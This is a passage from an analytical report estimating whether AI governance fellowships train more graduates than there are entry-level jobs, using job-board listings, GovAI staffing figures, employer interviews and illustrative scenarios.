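On Pivotal's figures, low odds deter experienced people long before they deter students. At odds of 3.5%, the professional would expect to lose almost £120 by spending three hours on an application. The undergraduate would break even on a two-hour application at odds of about 1 in 400. GovAI's odds in 2025 were about 1 in 222, so competition could get considerably worse before such a student had a financial reason to stop applying.

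## Whether training grew faster than the number of jobs

The expansion of training since 2023 would have left graduates no worse off if employers had created entry-level jobs as fast as programmes added places. GovAI's fellowships clearly grew faster than its staff. The field as a whole has no good yearly count of graduates or entry-level hires, so the comparison relies on job listings, a few employers' staff numbers and some guesswork.

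### How many people finish training

Żurek guessed in April 2026 that the 15 to 20 governance fellowships together produce graduates in the mid-hundreds each year. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek reported being less sure about governance than about any other part of the field.

A rough check suggests that the guess of 500 is reasonable. GovAI planned to host about 100 fellows in 2026, and IAPS took 29 in 2025. If these are two of the programmes, the other 13 to 18 would have to average between 21 and 29 graduates each to reach 500. That would make a typical programme nearly as big as IAPS's. Some are surely smaller, so 500 may be a little high.

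This total's growth is harder to estimate because there is no similar figure for earlier years. GovAI had more than three times as many fellows in 2025 as in 2023. MATS's summer cohort, which is mostly technical, grew by only 22% between 2025 and 2026. GovAI trains perhaps a sixth of the field's governance graduates, so its growth rate could differ considerably from that of other programs.

Technical fellowships are much bigger. Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from them in 2026. Most will look for technical work, but if one in twenty applied for governance jobs instead, they would add 100 to 125 candidates.

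### How many jobs employers advertise

The longest series of figures comes from 80,000 Hours' job board, which lists jobs that its staff think could help reduce the largest risks from AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), the board added an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, a rise of 67%. Nearly all of this growth came during 2023. The monthly count then levelled off before reaching a record in January 2025.

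These totals include technical research, engineering and office management. 80,000 Hours doesn't give separate monthly figures for policy, but it reports that demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high in 2024.

Part of the increase may come from how 80,000 Hours compiles the board. Its staff got better at finding jobs over the years, so they would have listed more even if employers had advertised the same number. Policy listings also rose around the time 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings, which may have led staff to search harder for policy jobs. But governments were setting up new AI institutes in the same months, so some of the rise is probably real.

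Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers every AI safety and security listing on the same board from 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026, using data supplied by 80,000 Hours. Of the 3,654 listings, 890 (24.4%) had a policy tag, or about 300 a year.

Żurek doesn't break the total down by year, but subtracting 80,000 Hours' own figures for 2023 and 2024 leaves between 1,640 and 1,790 listings for the 14 months from January 2025, depending on how many of the 2023 listings appeared before mid-March. The monthly average is 115 to 125, only 9% to 19% more than in 2024. This rough estimate assumes that both counts include the same kinds of job.

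| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI jobs listed per month | 63 | 105 | 115 to 125 (to early March 2026) |
| GovAI fellows in the year | about 24 | 36 | 81 |

In 2024, job listings grew faster than GovAI's fellowship places. In 2025, GovAI more than doubled its places, while listings rose only slightly. Over the whole period, listings almost doubled and GovAI's places more than tripled.

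If every programme had expanded at GovAI's rate, there would now be 70% to 85% more graduates for each listing than in 2023. If the others grew at about the rate of MATS's summer cohort, the ratio would have changed much less. Nobody knows how fast the other programmes grew, so the listings alone can't show that training grew faster than jobs across the field.

The number of listings may also differ from the number of jobs, because an employer may advertise one post twice or hire three people from one advert. Żurek thought neither happened often enough to matter much, but couldn't check. The data also include some expressions of interest and possibly some volunteer positions. The most serious gap is jobs that never reach the board, because employers either advertise them elsewhere or fill them privately. Żurek expects senior jobs to be especially likely to be missing for these reasons.

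The board has fewer jobs open at any one time than it lists over a year. In September 2025, the 80,000 Hours newsletter *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* mentioned more than 300 open AI safety roles. If a quarter of them involved policy, a graduate looking that week would have found about 75 policy roles, at all levels of seniority. Comparing those 75 with the 500 people who graduate in a year would make the market look far worse than it is, because new jobs open throughout the year.

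### How many of the jobs suit beginners

Most of the AI jobs on the 80,000 Hours board are for people with one to four years' experience, which the board calls junior, or five to nine, which it calls mid-career. 80,000 Hours found fewer entry-level or senior jobs. The junior and mid-career groups also grew the most as the total rose. 80,000 Hours told readers without experience that they would probably need to build their careers elsewhere before applying for most of the jobs it lists.

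The board's labels don't match a two-year limit. Someone with 18 months' experience counts as junior there and could apply for some junior jobs, but not for one that asks for four years. So the share of listings open to people with two years of experience or less is higher than the board's entry-level share but lower than its entry-level and junior shares combined.

Figures from June 2026 look much bleaker. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs open at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Four of them (6%) were accessible to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. The website analysed Anthropic separately and found almost the same share of early-career jobs.

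The website takes vacancies directly from employers' recruitment systems, so no editor chooses which jobs to include. A simple program then sorts them by seniority. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) explains that a job counts as accessible if its title contains a word such as "intern", "junior" or "fellow", or if the advert asks for two years' experience or less. A job with a word such as "senior", "lead" or "manager" counts as senior.

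This method could miss many jobs that beginners can get. Only 11 of the 69 adverts gave a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four. A "research engineer" job whose advert gives no minimum counts as neither senior nor accessible, even if the employer would hire a recent graduate. About 48% of the jobs had no senior title and no sign of being for beginners, so the true share open to beginners could be anywhere from 6% to about half. It could even be below 6%, because internships and fellowships count as accessible but aren't lasting jobs.

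The sample is also weak evidence about governance jobs. In AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026), 51 of the 69 jobs were at three organisations: Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models; the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit; and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute had six open jobs and METR had three. The count excluded GovAI because its vacancies page has no feed the program can read.

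Both sources also miss the many posts that employers fill without advertising. 80,000 Hours often hears from employers who would love to hire people with decades of experience but may not advertise publicly for them. If unadvertised posts are mostly senior, both sources exaggerate the share of all hiring that is open to beginners, but not necessarily the number of jobs for beginners, which is what matters to a recent graduate.

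### Which employers are hiring

Żurek sorted some of the listings by type of employer. The figures below assume that no employer falls into two groups.

| Employer | All listings, March 2023 to March 2026 | Listings with a policy tag | Policy listings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 84 | 28 |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 128 | 43 |
| Six AI companies | 645 | 90 | 30 |
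| 53 nongovernmental organisations | 440 | 131 | 44 |
| Universities and colleges | 229 | 51 | 17 |
| Employers that Żurek did not classify | 1,954 | 406 | 135 |
| Total | 3,654 | 890 | 297 |

Almost half of the policy listings come from unclassified employers. Many of these are small companies, and some may be think tanks or advocacy groups that Żurek didn't recognise. The table therefore gives minimum figures for each type.

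The UK AI Security Institute's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had 14 researchers in 2023, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. By 2026, the institute had over 100 technical staff, according to its advert for a new director, *Director AISI*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives roughly 100 employees in all, but this probably leaves out some staff, since the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams. These figures don't show how much of the growth came after 2024.

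The institute was still hiring late in 2026, despite a reorganisation of its parent department. Its advert for the Misuse Red Team, which tries to get AI models to help with dangerous tasks, had a deadline of 30 September. Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham's new government had decided to disband the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also reported that a member of the House of Lords feared the change would take 12 months and asked for reassurance that the institute could keep up its momentum.

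The AI Security Institute will get an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October. The institute gives its current funding as £66 million a year, so the new money would raise its budget by about 60% if it covers three years. Staff numbers may rise by less, because the institute also pays for computing power and research grants. The same package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will presumably need its own staff.

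Much of this hiring doesn't help people who trained in policy. Of the institute's 215 listings, 117 were tagged as research, the most common tag, and 71 involved software engineering. In July 2025, UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported a recruitment drive for experts on criminals' use of AI. Being young evidently doesn't hold back people with the right technical skills. Xander Davies, a computer scientist who leads a team of testers at the institute, was 25 when The New York Times visited.

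The New York Times put the 2026 funding of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at about $10 million, roughly a ninth of the British institute's. That budget can't pay for many new analysts, but it doesn't show whether the centre grew or shrank after 2024.

Federal jobs in general became harder to get in January 2025, when President Trump froze hiring for most civilian jobs. The administration then began looking for existing posts to cut. In February, 80,000 Hours saw more people searching its board for jobs in Washington. The cuts may therefore have hurt graduates both by closing posts and by sending experienced officials to compete for the remaining ones. But the search data don't show who was searching or how many found work.

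Probably few advertised AI posts were at risk. Public institutions other than the British institute account for 171 of Żurek's listings over three years, or 57 a year, including those from other British departments, the EU, Singapore, Australia and the United States. Even if half were US federal jobs, a complete halt to federal hiring would have removed fewer than 30 listings a year. The loss could be larger because agencies also advertise on their own websites.

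Some American states have started to hire. In July 2026, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed a full-time policy analyst job in Mather, California, to support the state's AI safety reporting system and review incidents. One listing is weak evidence of a trend, but new state laws create work that didn't exist in 2024.

The EU AI Office has provisional plans for about 40 posts in 2027. These suggest future demand but don't show how quickly the office hired between 2024 and 2026. Australia opened an AI security centre in 2026, and The New York Times lists similar bodies in Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. These are possible employers for graduates, but usually only for those with the right to work in the country.

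**Think tanks and other nonprofits** each advertise jobs rarely, though as a group they advertise often. The 53 nongovernmental organisations that Żurek identified posted 131 policy jobs in three years, an average of less than one a year each. Another 92 of their listings required outreach skills, such as communications, and some of those jobs were probably in advocacy. 80,000 Hours found that nonprofits posted more AI jobs than companies or governments for most of 2023 and 2024, but warned that it knows nonprofits best and may miss jobs elsewhere.

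**AI companies** need few policy people compared with engineers. Żurek counted 90 policy jobs posted by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek in three years, against 314 in information security. These companies could probably afford more policy staff. The figures don't show whether policy hiring sped up. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours reported fewer safety jobs at OpenAI than a year earlier and more at Google DeepMind, but this included all safety work, not just policy.

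### Staff and trainees at GovAI

GovAI publishes figures for both training and staff, which makes it possible to compare their growth inside one organisation.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal Fellows | about 24 | 36 | 81 | about 100 |
| Full-time staff at end of year | about 20 | 30 | 40 | not given |
| Research Scholars supported in the year | not given | 14 | 15 | 18 to 20 |

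Over two years, GovAI's staff doubled and its fellowships more than tripled. The number of one-year Research Scholar posts, the natural next step for a fellow who wants to stay in research, hardly grew. There were 2.6 fellows for each Research Scholar in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Competition for the 2025 posts was even tougher than this, because some of the 15 scholars had started the year before and GovAI names only 11 new ones.

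The number of new governance roles was also smaller than the growth in staff. GovAI more than doubled its operations team in 2024, partly to take over work that another charity had done for it, and in 2025 it hired recruiters, executive assistants and an office manager. Its research team grew by six in 2025, from 11 people to 17, while it added 45 fellowship places.

Still, this doesn't mean that GovAI trained too many people. Its fellowships are supposed to train people for governments, companies and other think tanks, and few fellows could expect to work at GovAI itself. The right number of fellows depends on how many people all those employers want to hire.

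Training can grow faster than jobs partly because fellowships are short. A GovAI fellowship lasts three months, so the 45 extra places in 2025 took up about as much working time as 11 full-time jobs. GovAI's total staff grew by 10 that year, almost the same increase in working time. With the money and desk space for one more person, an organisation can employ one analyst for a year or train four fellows, one after another. All four fellows will be looking for work within twelve months, whereas the analyst may stay for several years.

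GovAI planned more balanced growth for 2026, with nearly 25% more fellows, 20% to 33% more Research Scholars and a research team 25% to 50% larger. If it kept to those plans, the gap between its training and its research jobs stopped widening that year.

### An estimate of graduates per role

The listings and Żurek's guess about graduates allow a rough estimate for the whole field. The table below shows three sets of assumptions. The first favours graduates at every step, the second is only a plausible guess, and the third is unfavourable to graduates at every step.

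| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People finishing governance fellowships in a year | 400 | 500 | 600 |
| Share who then look for a governance role | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| **Graduates looking for a role** | **280** | **400** | **600** |
| Policy jobs listed on the 80,000 Hours board in a year | 365 | 330 | 300 |
| Real roles for each listing | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Governance roles at all levels** | **730** | **495** | **300** |
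| Share open to people with two years' experience or less | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| **Roles open to newcomers** | **292** | **99** | **18** |
| Graduates per role, all levels | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Graduates per role open to newcomers | 1.0 | 4.0 | 33 |

The first line is a reading of "mid-hundreds". The second allows for graduates who go straight into another fellowship and those who return to an old job or a degree. Over 10% of the fellows in Clay's review had gone straight into another fellowship at some point. The 70% and 80% are guesses because it is unknown how many graduates return to a job or degree.

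The figure of 300 listings is the average over Żurek's three years. The figure of 365 assumes that policy's share stayed at 24.4% as the total rose to 125 a month. The next line adjusts for jobs that never appear on the board, which nobody has counted. A value of 2 means half the jobs are missing from the board. Even a value of 1 could be too high, because some listings are duplicates or expressions of interest.

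The 6% comes from AIS Hiring Snapshot's mostly technical sample. The 40% would be about right if junior and mid-career jobs each made up two-fifths of the 80,000 Hours board and every junior job were open to people with two years' experience. The second assumption is generous, since some junior jobs require three or four years.

The estimate leaves out graduates from earlier years who are still looking for work, technical fellows, and people with policy master's degrees. Counting them would show tougher competition. The estimate also leaves out most jobs evaluating AI systems, which are governance roles but have no policy tag. At the UK institute alone, 131 of the 215 listings lacked one. Counting these jobs would improve the estimated odds for graduates who can program but do little for the rest.

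The unfavourable case of 33 graduates per role is very unlikely. GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. If that held for the 36 fellows of 2024, about 22 of them found one. That is more than the 18 roles for newcomers assumed for the entire field in the unfavourable case, and GovAI is only one of 15 to 20 programmes. Both figures could be right only if many of GovAI's fellows were experienced enough to take more senior jobs.

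The favourable case is also hard to believe, because it assumes that the job board misses as many jobs as it lists and that the missing jobs are just as open to beginners. The second assumption is doubtful because unadvertised jobs tend to be senior.

The true ratio is probably somewhere in between, with a few graduates for each role that a newcomer could get. Across all levels of seniority, there may well be more roles than graduates. The second premise of the oversupply argument is therefore likely to be true, but the evidence doesn't establish it, and the ratio for newcomers could still be close to one.

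The most useful missing figure is the share of governance jobs open to people with two years' experience or less. It differs almost sevenfold between the favourable and unfavourable cases, while the number of graduates looking for work and the number of roles at all levels each differ by less than threefold. If the share were 40%, there would be between 1 and 5 graduates looking for work for each junior job, and they might have little to worry about. If it were 6%, there would be between 6 and 33, and a surplus would be nearly certain.

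80,000 Hours could narrow the range without a new survey. It already sorts its listings by skill and experience, so it could count the policy jobs in each experience band for every year since 2023. That would also show whether beginners' jobs grew more slowly than the rest. A count of hires would be better, because a job open to beginners may go to someone with ten years' experience, but the largest employers would have to report how many people with two years' experience or less they hired each year.

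## Why posts stay open while trained candidates go unplaced

There may be more governance roles than graduates across all levels of seniority, but several graduates probably compete for each role that a newcomer could get. This may be because programmes train too many beginners, but employers may also be unable to take beginners on, or may need people with other skills or citizenships. The more these other explanations account for the gap, the weaker the third premise of the oversupply argument, that the gap comes from too much training.

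### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, think tanks, safety organisations, government bodies and foundations. MATS chose these organisations from its own knowledge of the field. Most of the interviews concerned technical safety, with fewer on governance. Teichman reported general impressions and didn't count how many people held each view.

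According to this account, many talented beginners are arriving but few senior people can supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, even if there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can choose their own projects. They also fear hiring the wrong person, so they rely on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone whose judgment they trust. References from academics don't help much, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

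Teichman describes the shortage of supervisors as a problem for technical organisations in particular, so it is less certain that governance organisations have it too. Some large organisations did have people free to supervise newcomers, but could not hire because of internal limits on staff numbers.

Most of the interviewees' recommendations were about judging candidates better. Some thought a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many people but produce less research. Mentors could also write a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as judgment, speed and independence. For governance trainees, the main recommendation was to place them in real policy work, such as at a congressional office or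 an agency, because they learn much less from a policy project done in isolation.

MATS has an interest in these conclusions because it runs fellowships and asked for donations at the end of the write-up. Teichman interviewed the people who do the hiring, not the candidates they turn down, so the interviews are good evidence of what employers look for but weaker evidence that a less experienced person couldn't do the work.

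### Supervisors' time

Governance organisations ask a lot of their senior people. GovAI's *Research Fellow* job description includes running a research agenda, informing policymakers and mentoring junior researchers such as GovAI's Seasonal Fellows. GovAI averaged 27 Seasonal Fellows per cohort in 2025, while its research team grew from 11 people to 17. If only the research team had supervised them, each member would have had about two fellows at a time. Outside supervisors presumably take on some of the fellows.

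Fellowships can use up the supervision time that junior employees would need. If every newcomer needs the same amount of help each week, the time, money and desk space for one employee for a year could instead go to four three-month fellows in succession. The employee would need less help over time and might eventually supervise others, whereas each new fellow starts from the beginning. When fellowships use up these resources, training is part of the reason employers can't hire. But if an organisation has no money for junior staff, its fellowship doesn't displace any junior hires.

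How many junior staff a think tank can take on depends on money for salaries as well as supervision, and many think tanks can't plan far ahead. On Think Tanks' *2026 State of the Sector Report* (2026), a survey of think tanks around the world, found that more than half rely mostly or entirely on grants for particular projects, and that 40% have less than three months of reserves. Promising a beginner two years of work would be risky for such an organisation. The survey covers think tanks of every kind, though, and those working on AI may have steadier funding because a few large donors care about the subject.

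### Experience of government

Teichman's interviewees said governance candidates most often lacked policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, what powers regulators have or how Congress differs from the executive branch. For instance, a computer scientist might know which property of a chip an export rule should cover, but not which office writes the rule or when its officials are still open to suggestions.

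Reading helps with the formal part of this, but it is a much harder way to learn whom to call, when a proposal stands a chance, or how to work with people from the other party. MATS Research concluded that people learn these things through internships and mentoring in government. Employers also wanted people who could explain technical problems to non-experts, accept partial wins and keep going when the process was frustrating.

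A beginner may therefore need a government job to get the experience that such jobs require. Horizon and Talos placements can provide that experience, but a fellow who spends three months on a research paper will probably still lack it.

Demand may also have moved away from researchers since the boom began. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a 2023 post by Sam Clarke, which reported that nonprofits, think tanks and AI companies wanted researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda. Newer data, still unpublished when the review appeared, suggest a strong need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both the technology and policy. If that is right, programmes that expanded to meet 2023 demand may now be training people for the wrong jobs.

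### Place, citizenship and clearance

People who work on American policy usually have to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, and people who work on EU policy usually have to be in Brussels. This starts with internships. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, advertised a 12-week, in-person internship in technology policy and encouraged applications from people who could attend for 20 to 40 hours a week. Someone in Manchester who did well on a remote fellowship would have to move to another continent for an internship that may be only part-time.

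Citizenship requirements are harder to overcome than distance. Some public posts require a law or policy degree, and others are open only to citizens or to people with a security clearance. The EU AI Office's planned posts, for example, are only for EU citizens, so a British graduate of a London fellowship can't apply, even if they know the AI Act well.

Graduates from outside the United States, Britain and the EU have fewer options. A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that most fellowships and jobs are in those places, and that the few open to applicants worldwide are for technical people. Programmes could make this worse by accepting the best applicants from any country without checking where they can work afterwards. But a programme that considered only citizens of the countries with the most jobs would turn away people who could advise their own governments.

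### Operations and political staff

Operations staff handle an organisation's contracts, finances, recruitment and events. Żurek, who interviewed five senior operations professionals, reports that these jobs are among the hardest to fill. Senior operations posts matter especially because a good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. An empty operations post can therefore be one reason a research post never opens.

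Junior operations jobs exist too. *Program Assistant, Artificial Intelligence* (McBrien, 2026) advertised a full-time job supporting the day-to-day running of the Lawfare Institute's AI research programme, which covers AI governance and catastrophic risk. A fellow who has spent three months writing about export controls might be able to do this job, but may not want it and has little evidence of organising experience to show an employer. GovAI's applied track includes event work, but most fellowships select and train people for research.

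Żurek heard that many openings for generalists in operations attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. For senior posts, organisations tend to find either committed beginners or experienced managers who don't share their concern about AI.

Congress has a different kind of mismatch. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...* that, in October 2026, apparently no member of the House of Representatives directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, was about to hire the first, as a fellow. Moran explained that in other offices, the person who handles AI also handles several other issues. Such an office might prefer someone who knows Congress well and has some knowledge of AI over an AI specialist. These jobs also fall outside the definition of a governance role because AI isn't their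 main work, though the people in them may advise on an important vote.

### Whether AI is taking over junior research work

Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, because AI agents now write whole features and experienced engineers are better than beginners at spotting bad code. This reasoning is specific to programming, and policy work is different enough that a similar forecast for policy jobs would need its own evidence.

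Many policy researchers use AI. APPAM's *2026 AI Survey*, run by an American association for public policy researchers, found that 84% of 322 respondents had used a general AI assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year. About two-thirds used AI tools at least weekly. On Think Tanks also found that 84% of think tanks use AI, commonly for writing, note-taking, transcription and research. The APPAM figure may be too high for the profession, because the association recruited respondents through its newsletter and social media, and people who use AI were probably more likely to answer.

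*Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis* (2026) seems to contradict this. It draws on a survey sent to 554 analysts at 94 British think tanks and in-depth interviews with eight analysts, and concludes that AI plays a "rather insignificant role" in their policy analysis. The analysts made limited use of it for menial tasks and for publishing their work, while people still came up with the ideas and formulated the policies. Both findings can be true, since an analyst who uses AI only to transcribe meetings still counts as a user. But interns and assistants often do the menial tasks, so AI could take over much of a beginner's work even if it plays a minor part in a think tank's analysis.

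None of these findings concerns hiring, so they don't establish that think tanks have cut junior jobs. Senior staff also have reason to keep people involved, since 80% of respondents in the APPAM survey named accuracy and reliability as a barrier to using AI more. Somebody has to check the output, though a beginner may not know enough to spot the mistakes.

Events in Congress suggest that AI can increase the need for experienced staff. Stan (2026) reported in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that congressional staffers were drafting legislation with Claude and ChatGPT, and that the lawyers who turn drafts into proper bills found that fixing the AI-written ones took longer than drafting the bills themselves. A draft that takes a junior staffer minutes to produce may therefore add to an expert's work. Rules also limit how much of the work AI can take over. McDaniel (2026)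 reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* that Senate offices may use chatbots but not the more advanced tools.

AI may also change what think tanks produce. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a large Washington think tank, argues that think tanks grew up when specialised research was scarce, and that AI has made it easy for anyone to create it. The writer therefore thinks Carnegie may publish less in the coming years. This is one person's intuition, but if it is right, it is bad news for fellows, because many fellowships train them to write this kind of research.

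### Too many researchers and too few advocates

Jason Green-Lowe argues that the field has been funding the wrong kind of work. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. Green-Lowe's 2025 series of forum posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, estimates that the United States had about 202 full-time governance researchers and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Advocates are people whose main job is to persuade decision-makers or the public, such as lobbyists and communications directors.

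Green-Lowe argues that research affects AI companies only indirectly, because somebody else has to draft a researcher's proposed policy as a bill and persuade legislators to pass it. One surveyor makes everyone more productive on a building site with a thousand workers, but if there is only one builder, four more surveyors add almost nothing, and it would be better to teach one of them to build. Green-Lowe therefore wants as many researchers as possible to move into advocacy, and the rest to work on specific bills.

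The count is rough. Green-Lowe made it from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, and kept the list of names private. It classes anyone with the title "fellow" as a researcher, so it may include some trainees. It also leaves out CAIP's ten staff, because CAIP was running out of money. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1 researchers per advocate, which is still high.

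Green-Lowe blames advocacy's lower funding on the funders' backgrounds. By a similar count, the five main funders of AI safety had the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and 5 with political ones. People may well favour work like their own, but these numbers don't establish that this is why advocacy gets less money. Tax law is another possible explanation, because donations to the main type of American lobbying group aren't tax-deductible and many foundations can't give to such groups at all.

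One reader defended research by arguing that *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the US vice president read, could not have succeeded without the months of research behind it. Green-Lowe replied that the scenario worked because it told a compelling story and left the research on secondary pages for anyone who wanted it. Another reader agreed that the research mattered but thought the scenario's authors should now spend more time meeting policymakers.

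A grantmaker who spoke to Żurek defended the funders by arguing that political experience is less useful than it seems, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked and often disagree about it. This is a fair reason to doubt any one advocate's advice, but a weaker reason to employ so few people who know how a bill becomes law. The grantmaker also had a personal stake in the question, having started grantmaking young.

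Green-Lowe also had an interest, because several funders had refused to support CAIP, which closed in 2025. A former colleague later wrote that CAIP's own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, were part of the reason.

Even if Green-Lowe is right about what the field needs, the ratio isn't evidence of unfilled jobs. Like the complaints about engineers that Arrow and Capron discussed, it is a claim about what employers *should* want. CAIP's closure left experienced advocates looking for work. If fellowships had trained a hundred more advocates that year, the trainees would have competed with them for the same jobs, unless donors had also paid for new ones. Beginners would have been the least likely to be hired, since most advocates in the field reportedly have more than ten years' experience.

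Training programs have neglected advocacy, though perhaps less than critics claim. The same former colleague counted more than ten fellowships for researchers and none that led directly into advocacy. A reader replied that an advocacy fellowship had run for the first time that year. Horizon also places people in Congress, where they learn much of what an advocate needs to know.

### Whether employers are too selective

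Employers say that good candidates are scarce, while rejected applicants see hundreds of people competing for each job. The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board tried to reconcile these views in a forum discussion about effective altruist organisations in general. The manager wrote that applicants often have excellent credentials but lack the background knowledge or the exact skills for the role. The manager added that even when a problem needs more people, each organisation can manage only so many, because larger teams are harder to coordinate.

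A critic answered that an employer with 300 good applicants will choose whoever can start with the least help. The critic contrasted this with technology companies during the pandemic, which needed people so badly that they hired imperfect candidates and trained them. If a lack of managers is what limits hiring, funders should pay for more managers and better training. Another commenter compared the field to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers.

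Grantmaking offers some support for the critics. Żurek describes how Julian Hazell got his first full-time AI safety job at Coefficient Giving straight after graduate school. The grantmaker Żurek interviewed thought it was usually better to hire a committed young person and let them learn than to bring in an experienced outsider. In one year, Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from 4 grantmakers to 10, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. These employers found ways to train beginners when they couldn't get experienced people, although their funding is also much more secure than that of most think tanks. Hiring beginners also had a drawback, since it meant having inexperienced grantmakers, which is what Green-Lowe complains about.

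The pandemic comparison is less convincing. Technology companies had large revenues and many managers, and several laid off thousands of people soon afterwards. A ten-person think tank that makes three bad hires may lose a year's work and its next grant.

Employers also have a point about fit. If hundreds of people apply for an operations job and hardly any are suitable, more applicants of the same kind won't fill it. But employers decide who is suitable, and outsiders rarely learn whether the rejected candidates could have done the job after three months of training. Data on how long posts stay empty and how well junior hires perform would help, but governance organisations publish almost nothing about their hiring.

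The middle estimate in the previous section had 400 graduates looking for work, 99 roles open to newcomers and 396 roles that required more experience. If employers opened a quarter of those 396 roles to newcomers, there would be 198 open roles, and the number of graduates per open role would fall from 4.0 to 2.0. Employers would have to open about three-quarters of the 396 to give every graduate a job. The inputs are partly guesses, but they suggest that employers could help many graduates by being less selective and would still leave many without a role.

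### Does mismatch refute oversupply?

Suppose there are 100 graduates and 100 junior roles, and each graduate can legally work in only one of three cities.

| Invented case | Washington | Brussels | London | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior roles | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Graduates who can work there | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Graduates hired | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| Roles left open | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
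| Graduates without a role | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In this case, the field as a whole has no oversupply, because there is one role for each graduate. But London does have one, with 50 graduates competing for 20 roles. If London trained 30 fewer people, every graduate there would have a role and employers could still fill all 20 posts. Training 30 more people who can work in Washington would fill the empty posts there.

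Mismatched skills also leave posts open and candidates unplaced, but people can learn skills more easily than they can change nationality. A surplus of researchers with no government experience may therefore be easier to reduce than a surplus in London.

This kind of mismatch probably can't explain the whole gap. In the middle estimate, even if all 400 graduates could work anywhere and do any junior job, they could fill only 99 roles, leaving about 300 unplaced. Those 300 lack jobs because employers want more experience, or because nobody has the money and time to take them on. But if the favourable estimate of one graduate per junior role is closer to the truth, mismatch could account for nearly everyone who is unplaced.

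The third premise is therefore doubtful for the field as a whole. Employers' limits explain at least part of the gap, and training fewer people wouldn't remove those limits, except where fellowships take up supervisors' time. The premise is more plausible for beginners trained only in research, especially those who can't work in Washington or Brussels. Programmes can train such people within months, while an organisation may need years to develop the managers it needs to employ them.

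## What happened to graduates who found no governance job

The fourth premise of the oversupply argument is that people who don't find governance roles leave the field or are harmed. Testing whether they leave would require following graduates who looked for a role and didn't get one, and none of the main programmes appears to have published such a study. Several publish a single figure for all their graduates, so readers have to infer what happened to those who didn't find a role.

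### A year after GovAI

About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a lasting governance role a year after their fellowship. This figure is the most useful because it applies at a fixed time and counts only lasting governance roles. According to GovAI, most of the other alumni are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including AI safety work outside governance.

If the same split held for the 36 fellows of 2024, about 14 lacked a longer-term governance role a year later. They might be doing doctorates they had always planned, or they might have applied for dozens of jobs and settled for something else. GovAI doesn't give the size of each group or report who had looked for a governance role, so the share of alumni who wanted one and didn't get it could be anywhere from almost nothing to 40%. The share who had left the field must be below 40%, since someone on a one-year research contract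 in AI governance is still in it.

The 60% figure is also a poor guide to the current market, because it describes people who trained before GovAI more than doubled its places, from 36 fellows in 2024 to 81 in 2025. GovAI wrote its report at the start of 2026, less than a year after the first of the 2025 fellows had finished. If the 2025 fellows found only as many roles as the 2024 fellows did, about 22, the rate would fall to 27%. That is probably too pessimistic, because GovAI reports that many of its 2025 graduates already have influential jobs, at employers such as the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. But people outside GovAI cannot yet tell whether the rate has fallen to, say, 45%.

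GovAI recently built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, which it plans to use to improve its selection and career support. If it published the results for each cohort, outsiders could see whether the larger cohorts did worse.

### What LinkedIn profiles can show

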